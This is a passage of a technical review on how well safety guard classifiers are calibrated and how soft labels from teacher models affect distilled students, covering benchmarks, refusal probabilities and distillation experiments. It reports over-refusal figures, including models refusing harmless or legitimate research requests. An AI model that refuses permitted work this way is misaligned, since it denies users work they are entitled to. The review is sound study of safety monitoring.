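Contextual calibration helped only two of the six guards on the mixed datasets. On responses, it raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards. It may still be worth trying when an engineer has no labelled messages, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the paper's averages.

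### Newer guards

Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards in September 2026, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Most guards read a message and predict a verdict, but LLaDA-Guard hides some of the message's words and computes the log-probability of those words, first assuming the message is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the logit of its harm score.

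The table shows six of the guards. ECE is in percent, and both ECE and log loss are averaged over seven datasets. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures ranking quality. It is averaged over six datasets because the seventh, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts with alarming wording ("how to kill a mosquito").

| Guard | Average ECE | ECE on OpenAI Moderation | ECE on PHTest | Average log loss | Average AUPRC |
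|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 0.33 | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.47 | 87.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 23.8 | 0.48 | 92.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 0.40 | 87.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 1.69 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 0.48 | 94.1 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranks messages best of the six but has the highest ECE. It also makes more overconfident errors than LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4's ECE is unremarkable, but its log loss of 1.69 is far worse than the 0.69 of a classifier that always returns 0.5. It must sometimes be wrong with near-total confidence, which the ECE alone would not show.

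LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, Brier score and log loss. It has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, but its average is lowest because none of its results is very bad. The paper also tests the same network as an ordinary guard that predicts a verdict, but compares the two versions on F1 and AUPRC, not on calibration. The low ECE could therefore come from the scoring method, the training data or the underlying model.

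ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare. WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI Moderation is 33.8% in Liu and colleagues' test and 20.6% in this one, and Llama Guard 3's ECE on XSTest is 13.9% and 7.7% respectively. Different instructions to the guards or different groupings of scores could each explain gaps this large. Hu used test sets in which half the messages were harmful and found an average ECE of 9.2% for WildGuard and 15.5% for Llama Guard 3, the reverse of their order in the table. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful messages in that test, a weakness that does not worsen its results on a set like PHTest. WildGuard's training data also overlapped with one of Hu's test sets. All four guards in the test had a lower ECE than the general-purpose models' average of 20.5%.

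Another problem is that scores for responses partly reflect the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave an average probability of 63% that the response was safe if the prompt was safe, and 16% if the prompt was harmful. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with safe and harmful prompts. The share of responses judged unsafe was higher with the harmful prompts, by 31 percentage points for WildGuard, 42 for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. A student trained on such a guard's scores would learn to score responses partly by their prompts.

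### Hard labels and saturated scores

The evidence so far suggests that the best calibrated guards are trained on hard, yes-or-no labels, so such labels don't always produce overconfident classifiers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, from July 2026, introduces ResponseGuard, a guard with 2 billion parameters that reads text and images and was trained on about 123,000 examples with hard labels. Its ECE is 4.3%, and a single temperature cuts that to 1.5%, though this is a best case if the temperature was fitted to the test items. LLaDA-Guard was also trained on hard labels.

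ResponseGuard is not especially accurate, with 17.2% of its verdicts wrong, but its confidence is useful because it is lower where errors are more common. When the half of cases with the lowest confidence are referred elsewhere, the error rate on the rest falls to 5.5%. This result comes from one family of benchmarks, and its cause is unclear. The guard compares each message with a few learned reference points for safe and harmful content and takes a smoothed maximum of the similarities, which may help keep scores away from the extremes. The paper did not test the alternative and does not attribute the low ECE to this design.

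Training on observed labels rewards scores that match the true frequency, so overconfidence must have another cause, such as a network that fits its training examples too closely or labels that hide disagreement. Hidden disagreement may affect Qwen3Guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), several Qwen models labelled its training data by vote, and a later distillation step, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, corrected some of the labels. Under a simple majority vote, a three-to-two split gives the same label as a unanimous vote, which makes these labels close to cut labels. Whether this contributes to the guard's high ECE is unknown, since no one has trained the same guard on the vote shares.

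*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on graded targets, which its developers construct from language models' output distributions. They compute its ECE against those same targets rather than observed labels, so the figures can't be compared with ResponseGuard's.

Reasoning guards have worse scores than either. They write out an argument before giving a verdict, and that argument usually determines the verdict, so the probability of the verdict token is close to 0 or 1. GuardReasoner-VL, the 3-billion-parameter guard that the ResponseGuard paper uses for comparison, writes about 238 tokens before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were close to 0 or 1.

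Saturation does little damage at a threshold of 0.5 but a great deal at a strict one. Suppose 3% of harmless messages and most harmful ones all score exactly 1. A threshold of 1 flags 3% of the harmless messages, and no higher threshold flags anything. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% then has no usable setting. At a 1% false positive rate, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) also found that reasoning models' scores were close to 0 or 1. The Iris guard's own score is the highest of 14 category scores, which is not necessarily a probability of harm but does take intermediate values. With at most 5% of safe items flagged, the guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, more than any other model in the comparison.

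Temperature scaling can spread out scores that are close to 0 and 1, but it cannot separate scores that are exactly equal. Averaging the guard's verdicts over several reasoning traces does not help much either. Two separately sampled traces led GuardReasoner-VL to different verdicts on only 2.5% of text items, so the average would stay at 0 or 1 for nearly all of them. A reasoning guard's "soft" labels are therefore, in practice, hard labels when used for distillation.

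### Guards and benchmarks with different policies

Every ECE in these tests is calculated on the assumption that the benchmark's labels are correct, but benchmarks differ in how they define harm. Suppose a guard's policy forbids mild insults and a benchmark permits them. If a tenth of the test messages are mild insults and the guard scores each 0.95, they can add 9.5 points to its ECE, even though the guard applies its own policy correctly.

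The Qwen3Guard report found that WildGuard fits the Aegis dataset well and is too strict for OpenAI Moderation. Liu and colleagues' calibration figures follow the same pattern, and Llama Guard 3's run the opposite way:

| Guard | ECE on Aegis | ECE on OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33.4% | 13.9% |

The guards' ranking reverses between the two datasets, which suggests that a good part of the measured error comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful, although other differences between the datasets could contribute. If one guard were simply more overconfident than the other, it should do worse on both.

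Qwen3Guard shows how policy affects a single model's scores. It has a third verdict, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On OpenAI Moderation, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, it has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode on every dataset, so its ECE of 26.9% on OpenAI Moderation is probably higher than it would be in loose mode.

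Some benchmark labels look doubtful even under the benchmark's stated policy. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items without seeing the existing labels, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over all items, the two models' kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 Aegis items they were only 0.68 and 0.61, while the models' kappa with each other was 0.91. The Aegis sample is small, and language models may share the same mistakes.

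Recalibrating a guard on a benchmark with a different policy lowers the ECE on that benchmark, but may do so by fitting the guard's scores to the wrong policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) instead audited a sample of benchmark items and reversed labels that contradicted its own policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) did this on a larger scale, using several language models and human adjudicators to relabel 32,460 items from nine datasets under one list of 15 harm categories. A calibration test on such labels would measure the error that remains when the guard and the benchmark share a policy. To measure this for a single guard, an engineer could have people label about a thousand messages under that guard's written policy.

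## Reading a graded probability from a teacher model

When the teacher is an open guard model, an engineer can compute a soft label from the logits of its two verdict tokens. But many teachers are general-purpose language models on a provider's servers, and the provider may return only a few token probabilities or none. In that case, the engineer can prompt the teacher to state its confidence, repeat the same prompt many times and count the verdicts, or average the answers of several teachers. These methods are not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

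### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the teacher computes them anyway. They are easy to read when every label is a single token. If a policy has the labels "hate_speech" and "hate_symbols", though, the probability of the first token, "hate", covers both. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) handles this by arranging the labels in a tree of tokens and running the model at each branching point. If "hate" has a probability of 0.8 and "speech" follows it with a probability of 0.75, the label "hate_speech" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

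Saturation is harder to fix. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) notes that training on human feedback has left recent models with "spiky" distributions, which put most of the probability on a few tokens. The verdict probabilities then cluster near 0 and 1, as they do in reasoning guards.

Stated confidence is available from any model, but it is coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and to give its confidence as a percentage. The model used only eight different percentages, and gave 95% for more than half of the sentences. This leaves few possible thresholds for setting aside uncertain answers. One threshold set aside the least confident 23.6% of answers and gave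 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold set aside 39.7%.

They recover finer values from the probabilities of the digits. Suppose the model writes "95%", but the first digit had a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8. The expected value is 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + 5 = 92. This method gave at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets. It works only if the provider returns token probabilities, and Amazon's Bedrock, which they used to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet, does not return them.

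The table gives their averages for Qwen3-32B over the four datasets, which cover sentiment, topics and product searches. The AUC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | ECE | AUC | Answers on the five commonest values | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.283 | 0.623 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.235 | 0.661 | 92% | 1.7 |
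| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.234 | 0.670 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in each of the two best guesses | 0.202 | 0.689 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.296 | 0.573 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Mean stated confidence over four sampled answers | 0.238 | 0.678 | 45% | 6.8 |

No method is close to well calibrated, and the ranking of the methods does not hold up elsewhere. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness and hate speech. They counted a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best and worst of three methods both used token probabilities. The average probability of the tokens in the rating had a calibration error of 0.180. Asking the model whether its own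 rating was correct, and using the probability of the answer "True", gave an error of 0.597. Stated confidence had an error of 0.459.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated confidence or token probability performs better can depend on how the evaluator measures them, even when the answers stay the same. To find out which method suits a given teacher and policy, an engineer probably has to test both on labelled messages.

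Graded probabilities carry some information that hard labels lose. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a model sorted texts into categories such as factual statements and the writer's opinion. For these two categories, among texts with the same predicted label, the model's probability for that label was associated with the share of human annotators who agreed with it. But using the probabilities instead of hard labels did not consistently improve later statistical analyses until human labels were used to correct them.

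### Repeated sampling

Suppose an engineer sends a chat model the question about household cleaners 20 times, and the model refuses 14 times. The estimated refusal probability is 14/20 = 0.70, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so 20 answers are barely enough to show that the model refuses more often than not. Halving the standard error takes 80 answers.

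If the model refuses all 20 times, the raw label is 1, the same as a cut label, but a model with a true refusal rate of 0.86 would also refuse all 20 times about 5% of the time. A common correction adds one imaginary refusal and one imaginary answer to the count, so 20 out of 20 becomes 21/22, or 0.95, and 14 out of 20 becomes 15/22, or 0.68.

Training tolerates some noise in individual labels because the student averages over similar messages. With a budget of 20,000 teacher answers, the student will usually learn more from one answer to each of 20,000 messages than from 20 answers to each of 1,000. Each label is then a single random draw from the teacher's possible answers.

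When the teacher's verdict is a single word, sampling it repeatedly at temperature 1 gives only a noisy estimate of the token probability and takes more compute than reading that probability directly. Sampling makes more sense when the provider hides token probabilities, or when the teacher writes a free-form answer that someone has to judge.

### Superhuman's writing classifiers

Frazer's *Soft Labels, Hard Wins* describes in unusual detail how Superhuman, a writing software company, built soft labels from several teacher models. The company's classifiers identify the type of text, such as a résumé or a student essay, or decide whether an email is high-stakes. They do not detect harm, so the case is evidence about the technique but not about safety classifiers.

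The team found that about 99% of the teachers' raw predictions lay above 0.95 or below 0.05. Stated confidence gave softer numbers but performed significantly worse than token probabilities. Frazer suspects that the team had not tuned the prompt enough and lacked a labelled sample for correcting the stated values. They kept the token probabilities and tried to soften them in several steps:

1. They used teachers from two model families, GPT and Gemini, because models from different developers are more likely to disagree. These were also the families, among those the team could use, that returned token probabilities together with structured answers.
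2. They included a deliberately weaker model, such as a GPT mini. The strongest models put most labels above 0.98.
3. They merged variants of the same label. GPT and Gemini return only the most likely tokens, and many of these differ only in capital letters or spaces. The team added their probabilities together and spread whatever was missing over the labels that had not appeared.
4. They took the arithmetic mean over the teachers.
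5. They applied a temperature that depended on the length of the text, since a short text contains less evidence about what its writer is doing.

Even after averaging, the labels were 100% when all teachers agreed, 83% when one disagreed and 66% when two did. Six nearly certain teachers would produce these numbers, because averaging their probabilities amounts to counting votes, and five votes out of six is 83%. A five-to-one vote means an 83% probability only if the majority is right in 83% of such splits, and nothing in the procedure ensures that.

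The weaker teacher adds disagreement, but not necessarily on ambiguous texts. If it alone mislabels one easy text in ten, those texts get a label of 0.83 despite being clear-cut. Mistakes that all the teachers share are worse, because they give the wrong class a probability near 1. Frazer cites research that frontier models are becoming more alike, which would make shared mistakes more common.

Temperature has little effect on extreme probabilities. In a yes-or-no case, a temperature of 2 lowers 0.83 to 0.69 but 0.999 only to 0.97. Frazer regards this as an advantage because confident examples stay mostly as they were, but unanimous errors stay too. The team set the boundary between short and long texts at around 500 characters after looking through several examples by hand, without fitting it to labelled data. The rule would be doubtful for a safety classifier, because even a five-word text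 can be an unmistakable threat.

Training on the soft labels improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 10% over hard labels across three classifiers. This is a gain in ranking quality, and Frazer reports no calibration measure.

It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from using soft labels. The hard labels came from an earlier labelling exercise rather than from rounding the new soft labels, so the two sets could differ in quality. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that reported gains from soft labels may reflect better top labels. Frazer checked for this and found that the top label differed in only 2% of cases, which is fairly good evidence that the extra information helped. But 2% could still matter for rare classes. If a class makes up 4% of all texts, changes to 2% of the labels could affect up to half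 of its examples.

### Estimating the probability of a refusal

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so a model's refusals look like a ready-made safety label. The quickest estimate of a refusal probability uses the opening words of the answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a list of openings, such as "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate", where the probability of each opening is the product of its token probabilities:

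P(refuse | x) = Σ_y Π_t P(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here x is the user's message and y runs over the openings on the list. The sum counts some answers twice if one opening is the beginning of another. The list also contains "No,", and a helpful model might well begin its answer that way when a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used the log-probability of a single opening, "I can't", as a proxy for refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. About 88% of the model's refusals began this way. The proxy reached an AUC of 0.764 on a balanced sample, which means it ranks a refused message above an answered one about three times in four. It can be very low even when the model is certain to refuse, if the refusal begins with other words.

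One can also ask the model directly whether it would comply with a request or refuse it. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) numbers the two options 0 and 1 and reads the probability the model gives each digit, then repeats the question with the options swapped and averages the results. The paper says that nobody has validated this as a measure of what the model would do.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 3 8B to begin each answer with one of two special markers, one for refusals and one for ordinary responses. The probability of the refusal marker is a single number for each message, with no list of phrases to maintain. In the paper's subtitle, calibrating refusals means only setting a threshold, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probability itself may not be perfectly calibrated.

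Judging complete answers is slower but does not depend on particular words. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models and collected 20 answers per prompt from each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts had answers with different labels.

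The refusal probability depends on how the engineer counts partial answers. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Its refusal probability is 0.50 if partial answers count as compliance, 0.85 if they count as refusals and 0.77 if the engineer leaves them out. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses written rules for such cases. An evasive reply without content counts as a refusal, and so does an answer that stays on topic but omits the harmful details. The second rule makes sense for measuring safety, but a user who gets that answer might not call it a refusal.

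The soft label also depends on the judge. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. One labeled 87.0% of the answers as refusals and the other 80.4%, so changing the judge shifts the average soft label by almost seven percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of prompts whose label varied across the five seeds from 5.1% to 23.6%. A refusal probability therefore depends on the model, the temperature, the judge and the rule for partial answers.

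### Why a refusal probability is not a harm probability

Even an exact refusal probability would describe only the teacher's behaviour, and models refuse for reasons other than safety. Safety is only one of the five refusal categories in the dataset that Jain and colleagues used. A model should also decline an incomplete question, for example, or correct a false premise, such as that George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*.

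Models also refuse harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives the example of a request to translate into French a question about making chlorine gas. The translation is a legitimate task, but the wording can trigger a refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates on identical biology prompts ranged from 0.6% for three of the models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6, so the rates can't all reflect how harmful the prompts are. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of legitimate research requests and 51.9% of borderline ones.

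The opposite error is common in small models. Habibi and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B failed to refuse 37.3% of harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of harmless ones. If a share h of some group of messages is harmful, and these rates apply to the group, the expected refusal rate is

r = 0.627h + 0.012(1 − h).

When half the messages are harmful, r is 0.32, so a student that copied the refusal rate perfectly would understate harm by 18 percentage points. Solving the equation for h would correct the scores only if the two rates were the same for every kind of message. Larsen's results suggest that they are not. Copyright requests drew full compliance 45.9% of the time and very unstable labels, while the few prompts about self-harm drew almost the same label every time. A middling refusal probability may just mean that the developer's policy on a topic is unclear.

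### Graded refusals as training labels

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained a classifier to predict from a question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it, and reached 76% accuracy. They found that ChatGPT's answers lay on a continuum from compliance to refusal, but reduced them to two classes for training. For future work, they proposed asking each question several times and predicting the likelihood of a refusal.

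Later studies collected graded information and then discarded it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) computes the share of annotators who saw an answer as a refusal, then rounds it to 0 or 1 before training a classifier. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) samples 25 answers per prompt. For one of its datasets, it drops every prompt on which fewer than 80% of the answers clearly point the same way, and so loses the prompts for which a soft label would differ most from a hard one.

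No published study appears to have trained a student on graded refusal probabilities and measured whether the student's scores are calibrated. The experiment would be fairly easy because, unlike with harm, an engineer can measure the true frequency of refusal as precisely as needed by sampling more answers.

Wang and colleagues come closest, though they used stated confidence instead of refusals. They had GPT-5-nano rate texts and give its confidence in each rating, and they divided the rating scale into about ten classes. They assigned the stated confidence to the class containing the rating and split the remaining probability equally among the other classes. A small BERT model trained on these targets had an average ECE of 0.228 over nine datasets, compared with 0.403 for the teacher. On hate speech, the BERT model's ECE was still very poor at 0.468, compared with 0.659 for the teacher.

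The comparison is between student and teacher, so it does not show whether a student trained on hard labels would have done as well. Splitting the remaining probability equally among the other classes is also crude. At a confidence of 0.9 with ten classes, a neighbouring class and the class at the opposite end of the scale both get 0.011, though the neighbouring class is surely more likely to be correct.

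Recalibrating the teacher worked much better than distilling it. Platt scaling, fitted on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset, cut GPT-5-nano's average ECE to 0.023 and its Brier score from 0.376 to 0.161, while the student's Brier score was 0.248. Wang and colleagues object that Platt scaling squeezes the scores into a narrow range near the base rate, where they do little to distinguish individual texts. That is a drawback for setting thresholds, but the squeezed scores were still more accurate forecasts than the student's, as measured by Brier score.

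## Distillation experiments on images and language models

Most controlled comparisons of soft and hard labels come from language modelling and image classification, where correct labels are plentiful. Experimenters can therefore compare a student's scores with the correct labels as well as with its teacher's scores.

### Full probabilities and top choices in language models

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Apple, provides the cleanest comparison. The paper is mainly about predicting how good a student will be from its size, its training data and its teacher, but it also reports calibration measurements. A language model predicts the next token of a text, so it is a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary (32,168 here). The token that actually comes next is an observed label.

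The students in the main calibration experiment all had 198 million parameters and were trained on about 4 billion tokens of web text. Their seven teachers had between 198 million and 7.75 billion parameters. One group of students learned from the teacher's full probabilities (soft labels), and the other from only the teacher's most likely token (a cut label). Neither group's loss used the real next token.

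Busbridge and colleagues compared each student's confidence with the actual next token, the teacher's top choice, and the teacher's own confidence. To compare the two models' confidence, they grouped predictions by the student's confidence and averaged the gap between student and teacher. The table gives the results in percent for four of the seven teachers.

| Student trained on | Compared with | 198M teacher | 975M teacher | 2.72B teacher | 7.75B teacher |
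|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Real next token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full probabilities | Teacher's top choice | 38.5 | 27.3 | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| Full probabilities | Teacher's confidence | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Top choice | Real next token | 38.7 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| Top choice | Teacher's top choice | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Top choice | Teacher's confidence | 37.4 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 16.1 |

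The students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated when tested against real text, while those trained on its top choices were badly overconfident. When the test labels were the teacher's top choices instead, the students trained on top choices were the better calibrated ones. An evaluator with only those labels would therefore have picked the students that were overconfident on real text.

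Hard labels do not necessarily cause overconfidence. The smallest teacher was the same size as the students and was trained on real next tokens, which are hard labels, yet its ECE was 0.7%. Observed labels and soft labels therefore produced about equally good calibration here, and only rounding the teacher's probabilities to hard labels made it worse.

Training on 128 billion tokens, about 32 times as many as before, lowered the ECE against real text for students trained on full probabilities but raised it for those trained on top choices. This is expected, because truncated labels make the loss lowest at incorrect probabilities, and more data brings the student closer to them. Larger teachers reduced the error, probably because a small student predicts a large teacher's choices less accurately and so is less confident.

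In the third row of the table, the gap between student and teacher grows to 9.0% with the largest teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* attributes the gap to parts of the teacher's distribution that a small student struggles to learn. But some gap would appear even if the student did as well as its size allowed, and a student can be less confident than its teacher and still be well calibrated. Suppose the student cannot tell two passages apart, and the teacher gives one token 0.9 in the first passage and 0.1 in the second, with a second token getting the rest. The student's best score for each token is 0.5. It is less confident than the teacher by 0.4, but it is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

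These results all depended on well-calibrated teachers, whose ECEs were between 0.4% and 0.7%. This may be because most of them were trained on each text only once and had little chance to overfit. Later fine-tuning can worsen calibration. *FIRST* (2024), a paper on distilling fine-tuned language models, describes "tuning-induced miscalibration" in teachers and recalibrates the probabilities of their five most likely tokens before training the student. Guard models are usually fine-tuned too, so they may resemble overconfident image classifiers more than the well-calibrated teachers in these experiments.

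### Overconfident teachers in image classification

In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 image classifiers into two small networks on CIFAR-100. They measured each teacher's calibration error over all 100 class probabilities, using groups of equal size, and compared it with the student's accuracy. The R² in the table is the share of variation in student accuracy that a straight line fitted to the results explains.

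| Student | R² with teacher's calibration error | R² with teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Across 17 teachers, those with better calibration produced more accurate students, and a teacher's calibration predicted its student's accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did. Both comparisons measured the students' accuracy, so they do not show whether calibrated teachers produce calibrated students. The teachers also differed in architecture, so the correlation alone does not show that calibration caused the difference in student accuracy.

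Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting an overconfident teacher's label p into a calibrated part and an error. They assume that the error points entirely at the correct class, which the hard label y marks with a 1:

p = (1 − k) · p_cal + k · y

Here k runs from 0 for a calibrated teacher to 1 for a completely overconfident one. The student's loss already gives the hard label a weight of 1 − λ and the teacher's label a weight of λ. Substituting the expression for p gives

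L = −(1 − λ + λk) · y log q − λ(1 − k) · p_cal log q

where q is the student's prediction and each product is summed over the classes. In their CIFAR-100 experiments λ was 0.9. With a calibrated teacher, 90% of the weight falls on informative soft labels. At k = 0.5 that share is down to 45%, and at k = 1 the student is simply learning hard labels.

The assumption about the error is reasonable for photographs that the teacher has already learned to classify correctly. It fails when an engineer distils a guard on new, unlabelled messages, because the error pushes the probability toward the guard's own verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. If the calibrated probability for the question about household cleaners is 0.7 and k is 0.5, the teacher returns 0.85. As k approaches 1, the soft label becomes a cut label, which is worse for calibration than an observed one.

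A second experiment did measure student calibration. Kim and colleagues divided the teacher's logits by an extra temperature of 1.5 before distillation, with these results for two pairs of networks:

| Teacher and student | Teacher's ECE | Teacher's ECE, softened | Student's ECE | Student's ECE with softened teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% | 8.7% |
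| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | 11.2% | 3.0% | 11.1% | 3.6% |

Softening the teacher greatly improved both students' calibration and raised their accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In the first pair, however, the student remained much worse calibrated than its teacher, so correcting the teacher did not remove the error that arose in the student. The first pair also fits poorly with the correlation across the 17 teachers. Softening raised this teacher's error on the measure used for that correlation from 0.081 to 0.131, yet the student became more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher offsets the extreme hard labels in the rest of the loss.

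The paper reports no ECE for a student trained on hard labels alone, so the experiment compares only two kinds of soft label. It also doesn't test applying a temperature to the finished student, which takes less compute. If a student copied its teacher's logits perfectly, it would give the same scores whether the temperature was applied to the teacher before distillation or to the student afterward.

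### Blended training images

Two studies tried to get a calibrated student by changing the training images. Both used mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, so the loss penalizes a network that predicts "cat" with near certainty.

In Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, the teacher receives only the original images. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities on those images and from the true labels on the blended ones. The experiments also included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of blending them. The table gives ECE in percent for one pair of networks on each dataset.

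| Dataset | Classes | Teacher | Hard-label student | Plain distillation | With mixup | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.8 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

Blending made the students better calibrated than their teachers. It is unclear how much distillation contributed, because the study has no student trained on blended images without a teacher.

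For safety classifiers, the plain distillation column matters more. Soft labels from an uncorrected teacher lowered ECE on the datasets with 100 or 200 classes but raised it by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points in all six comparisons with ten classes. This is only weak evidence that distillation helps calibration less when there are fewer classes, because Mishra and colleagues divided the distillation loss by the number of classes, so the teacher's influence differed between datasets. They report that without this division the CIFAR-100 student was more accurate but worse calibrated.

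In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) showed the blended images to the teacher as well. Their student, a small MobileNet, learned CIFAR-100 only from the teacher's probabilities. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points (positive means overconfident) and the student's ECE in percent.

| Teacher | Teacher's excess confidence | Student's, plain | Student's, mixup | Student's ECE, plain | Student's ECE, mixup |
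|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The most overconfident teacher produced the most overconfident students, and the clearly underconfident one produced underconfident students. Mixup lowered confidence relative to accuracy in all four cases. This improved calibration for the three overconfident students and worsened it for the fourth, although the paper states that mixup improves calibration at every temperature. Raising the distillation temperature from 2 to 10 had a similar effect, lowering ECE for the three overconfident students and raising it from 3.6% to 6.7% for the underconfident one.

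Medina and colleagues also claim that their method cuts overconfidence tenfold compared with a baseline student trained without distillation, but some of the baseline figures cannot be right. On CIFAR-10, the baseline has an accuracy of 96.4% and an average confidence of 98.6%, so its ECE can be at most about 5%, but the reported value is 10.7%. On ImageNet, the reported ECE is 12.7%, but ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 15.9 points. The CIFAR-100 baseline ECE of 14.2% is consistent with the reported accuracy and confidence, and the distilled students have far lower ECEs.

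### Correcting the teacher's probabilities

An engineer can also change the soft labels instead of the images, for example by averaging the predictions of several teachers. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) trained a single translation model on the average predictions of several models, and that model was significantly better calibrated than models trained in the usual way. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct answer to the others, improved the calibration of individual models but significantly worsened that of the ensemble. Averaging already softens predictions, so adding label smoothing may make them too soft.

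*Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation* (2022) uses the teacher to detect when the student is miscalibrated, and on that basis trains the student on either the teacher's probabilities or the observed words. On a set of translated talks, its student had an ECE of 1.27%, compared with 6.43% for a model trained with label smoothing, which was itself better calibrated than one trained on hard labels.

The most elaborate correction is in Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, which distils BERT, a language model from 2018, into smaller text classifiers. It has two steps:

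1. The teacher gets extra training with a loss that nearly ignores examples it already classifies confidently and correctly. The loss also rewards the teacher for spreading out its probabilities when it is wrong or unsure.
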